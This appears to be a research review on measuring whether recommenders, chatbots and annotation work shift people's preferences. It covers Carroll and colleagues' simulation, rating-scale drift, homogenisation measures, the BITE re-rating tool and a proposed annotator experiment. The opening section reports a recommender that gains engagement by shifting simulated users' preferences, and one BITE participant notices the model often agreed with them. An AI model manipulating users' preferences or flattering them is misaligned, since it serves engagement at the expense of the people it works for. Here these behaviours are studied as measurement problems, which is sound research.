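A company may have years of records but no unexposed group to compare with. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes simulating that comparison for systems that choose which videos or articles to show people.

The researchers first train a neural network on records of what users saw and what they chose. The network estimates each user's changing preferences by assuming a fixed rule, in which the probability of choosing an item rises exponentially with how much the user values it, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The network can then simulate how the same users' preferences would change if a recommender showed them items at random. The researchers call these changes natural preference shifts and use them as the baseline.

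To judge a real recommender, researchers ask how much users would have valued its items if the users' preferences had developed naturally. A large gap between that value and the items' actual value to them suggests that the recommender has changed what users like.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. A recommender that planned for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that looked only one step ahead. But the long-term planner scored −1.09 when judged by users' natural preferences, while the one-step recommender scored 2.01. When the researchers penalised the long-term planner for moving users away from their initial and natural preferences, its engagement score fell to 5.28, but its score by natural preferences rose to 4.57.

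With real users, a company would have to rely on the network's estimates. The network estimated that the unpenalised planner scored 2.05 when judged by natural preferences, but the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised version higher, at 3.88. The estimates were good enough to choose the safer of the two systems, but not to measure how far each had shifted people's preferences.

The researchers built the simulation so that a long-term planner would gain by shifting preferences, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. The assumed rule linking preferences to choices could also be wrong, in which case the network might record a change in taste when users had only become more careful.

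A random recommender also influences users, because a random selection from a catalogue full of celebrity news will mostly be celebrity news. The baseline is even harder to define for a chatbot, since random text would be useless. A developer might use the reference model instead, but that model is biased too.

### When the scale changes instead of the preference

A person who rates an assistant's warmth at 70 in January and 80 in June may find it warmer or may have started giving higher ratings in general. Survey researchers distinguish the two with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fixed cases that respondents rate on the same scale as their other answers. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) used descriptions of imaginary people's careers, relationships and fitness to learn how each respondent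 used a 0-to-10 life satisfaction scale.

For AI ratings, the anchor could be a stored reply. Suppose a rater gives the stored reply 60 in January and 70 in June, while their rating of the assistant rises from 65 to 80. If the stored reply's ten-point rise reflects a more generous use of the scale, the assistant's real gain is only five points.

The correction assumes that the rater still sees the stored reply in the same way, but exposure to models may change this. After months with a very warm assistant, a rater may find a neutral reply colder than before and rate it lower. A researcher who treated the lower rating as a change in scale use would remove part of the effect they wanted to measure. The anchors should therefore differ in qualities that raters are likely to judge the same way after the exposure. In a study of warmth, replies with obvious factual errors might work.

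*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) found that most respondents treat the steps on a survey scale as equal or nearly so, and that deviations from this have little to do with social background. This gives some reassurance about comparisons between people. But the finding concerns differences between people, so it doesn't rule out a change in how one person uses the scale over several months.

Asking people to choose between two answers avoids most of the problem because they don't have to give a number, but their categories can still shift. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, then repeat the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The changes weren't random, because both readings followed much the same sequence of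 functions, starting one step apart. One reader is a very small sample, but the case shows that labels can change systematically without any obvious change in values.

### Measuring whether a population has become more alike

To study homogenisation, researchers need a measure of variety for the whole group. For a choice between two answers, one simple measure is the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree. If a share p of the population prefers A, this is

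2 × p × (1 − p)

The chance of disagreement is 48% when 60% of a population prefers A, 42% when 70% does, and 9.5% when 95% does. It is also 48% when 40% prefers A, so the majority could reverse without any change in measured diversity.

The measure also counts random answers as variety. If everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake 10% of the time, two people will disagree 18% of the time. Better attention checks would reduce this figure, and the drop would look like homogenisation. Researchers can correct for this by asking the same people the same questions twice and estimating how much of the disagreement comes from unstable answers.

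Opinions in people's own words are harder to measure because someone has to decide which texts are alike. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. Their agreement was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When they rated some pairs again in reverse order, every rating stayed within one point of the first. Each annotator was therefore fairly consistent, but they seem to have differed on what it means for two texts to say the same thing. This leaves researchers without a firm human standard for checking an automatic measure of variety in meaning, which may partly reflect differences in wording.

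### Rating an answer again after acting on it

Developers usually ask for a rating before the user has tried the advice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces BITE, a browser extension for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that asks again later. If a conversation concerns one of nine subjects, such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE asks the user to rate it. When the user later opens a Gmail message that is on the same subject and shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows the old question and answer and asks for a new rating. For example, someone who asked about holiday destinations might rate the advice again when a booking confirmation arrives. Users can also choose to share their browsing history from between the two ratings.

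Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust fell in 32 of those 71 and rose in 8. The p-value, the chance of a shift at least this large if nothing had really changed, was 0.045. Relevance changed more often, but with more movement in both directions.

The evidence for the fall in trust is weak. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five qualities, and even if none had changed, five independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23% of the time. The clarity results also suggest that the tests used very few independent observations. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, which would be almost impossible by chance if the changes were independent, yet the reported p-value is 0.068. The usual approximation for this test gives the same p-value for only four falls of different sizes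 and no rises. The researchers may therefore have compared one average per participant, which would be sensible because one person's ratings tend to move together.

BITE had no comparison group, so time alone, hindsight or being asked twice could have lowered the ratings. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more aware of how often the model agreed with them. The emails are also only a rough sign that someone has acted on an answer. Most of the recorded conversations concerned homework, where an email may be a poor measure of how useful the advice was.

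Even a reliable fall in trust might not be a change of preference. One participant confidently repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned that the policy no longer applied. This person may have wanted accurate answers all along and only later learned that this one was wrong. The second rating would then record the same preference more accurately, which is a good reason to collect it.

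Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory, and BITE's method is more valuable than its first results. A larger trial could ask some users to rate an answer again after a related event and others at a random time. It could also include answers that nobody had acted on.

### What the main studies leave open

The table shows the design of each study and the main explanations, apart from a lasting change of preference, that it can't exclude.

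| Study | Design | Explanations still open |
|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues | Same people judge repeated pairs over two weeks | Ordinary drift, the effect of being asked, tiredness |
| Treiman and colleagues | Random assignment, then the same game without AI training | A wish to be consistent within one game |
| Markiewicz and colleagues | Same texts before and after annotation work | The calibration session, a second reading |
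| Kirk and colleagues | Random doses over four weeks | A temporary effect, a changed use of the scale |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Random assignment, with opinions measured after one task | A temporary effect |
| Cheng and colleagues | Random assignment, with judgements measured after one reply or conversation | A temporary effect, a changed view of one event only |
| Teng and colleagues | Same acts rated before, after and two weeks later | Extreme first ratings returning toward the average |
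| Glickman and Sharot | Judgements made alongside an AI or other people | A temporary effect |
| Qiu and colleagues | Breaks in a trend at model releases | Different users, changes in what the model can do |
| Carroll and colleagues, on recommender systems | Simulated natural drift | Real users who behave differently from simulated ones |
| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | Same answers rated again after a related event | New facts, hindsight, the effect of being asked |

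### A study of whether annotation changes annotators

To settle whether annotation changes annotators, researchers would have to begin before people start the job. A data vendor with more applicants than places could randomly choose who starts now and who waits six months. Researchers would then randomly split those who start into three groups. Two groups would compare the same answers, one under guidelines that favour brevity and the other under guidelines that favour detail. The third would be paid the same to check those answers for spelling mistakes, without judging which is better.

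The two sets of guidelines are the most important part of the design because tiredness, practice and exposure to AI text should affect both groups of raters in much the same way. If people acquire a taste from annotating, the two groups' preferences should move in opposite directions. The group that checks spelling would help separate the effect of judging answers from the effect of reading them, and the group that waits would show how much preferences ordinarily drift.

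Everyone would take the same test before the work begins, after three months of work, and again three months after it ends. Another random group of applicants would skip the first test, to show whether taking it had changed later answers. Each test would contain stored pairs that nobody had seen at work, including texts written by people, and would repeat some pairs with the positions reversed. The instructions would ask participants which answer they would want for themselves. Participants would also rate a few replies that stay the same in every test, to reveal changes in how they use the scale. Finally, they would answer questions about their wider values and make a choice with real consequences, such as which newsletter to receive for a month, to show whether any change extended beyond rating.

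The main result would be how much further one guideline group moved toward brief answers than the other. If each person judged only one pair and 12% reversed their choice for no particular reason, the study would need about 750 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Having each person judge dozens of pairs would reduce that number, though not in proportion, because one person's answers tend to change together. The researchers would also have to keep testing people who quit, since those who dislike the guidelines may be the first to leave.

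If the groups' preferences differed only during the job, that would mean annotators had learned to apply a standard at work. If the groups still preferred different answers three months after the work ended, including in texts unlike those they had rated, annotation would have changed their preferences in the strict sense.
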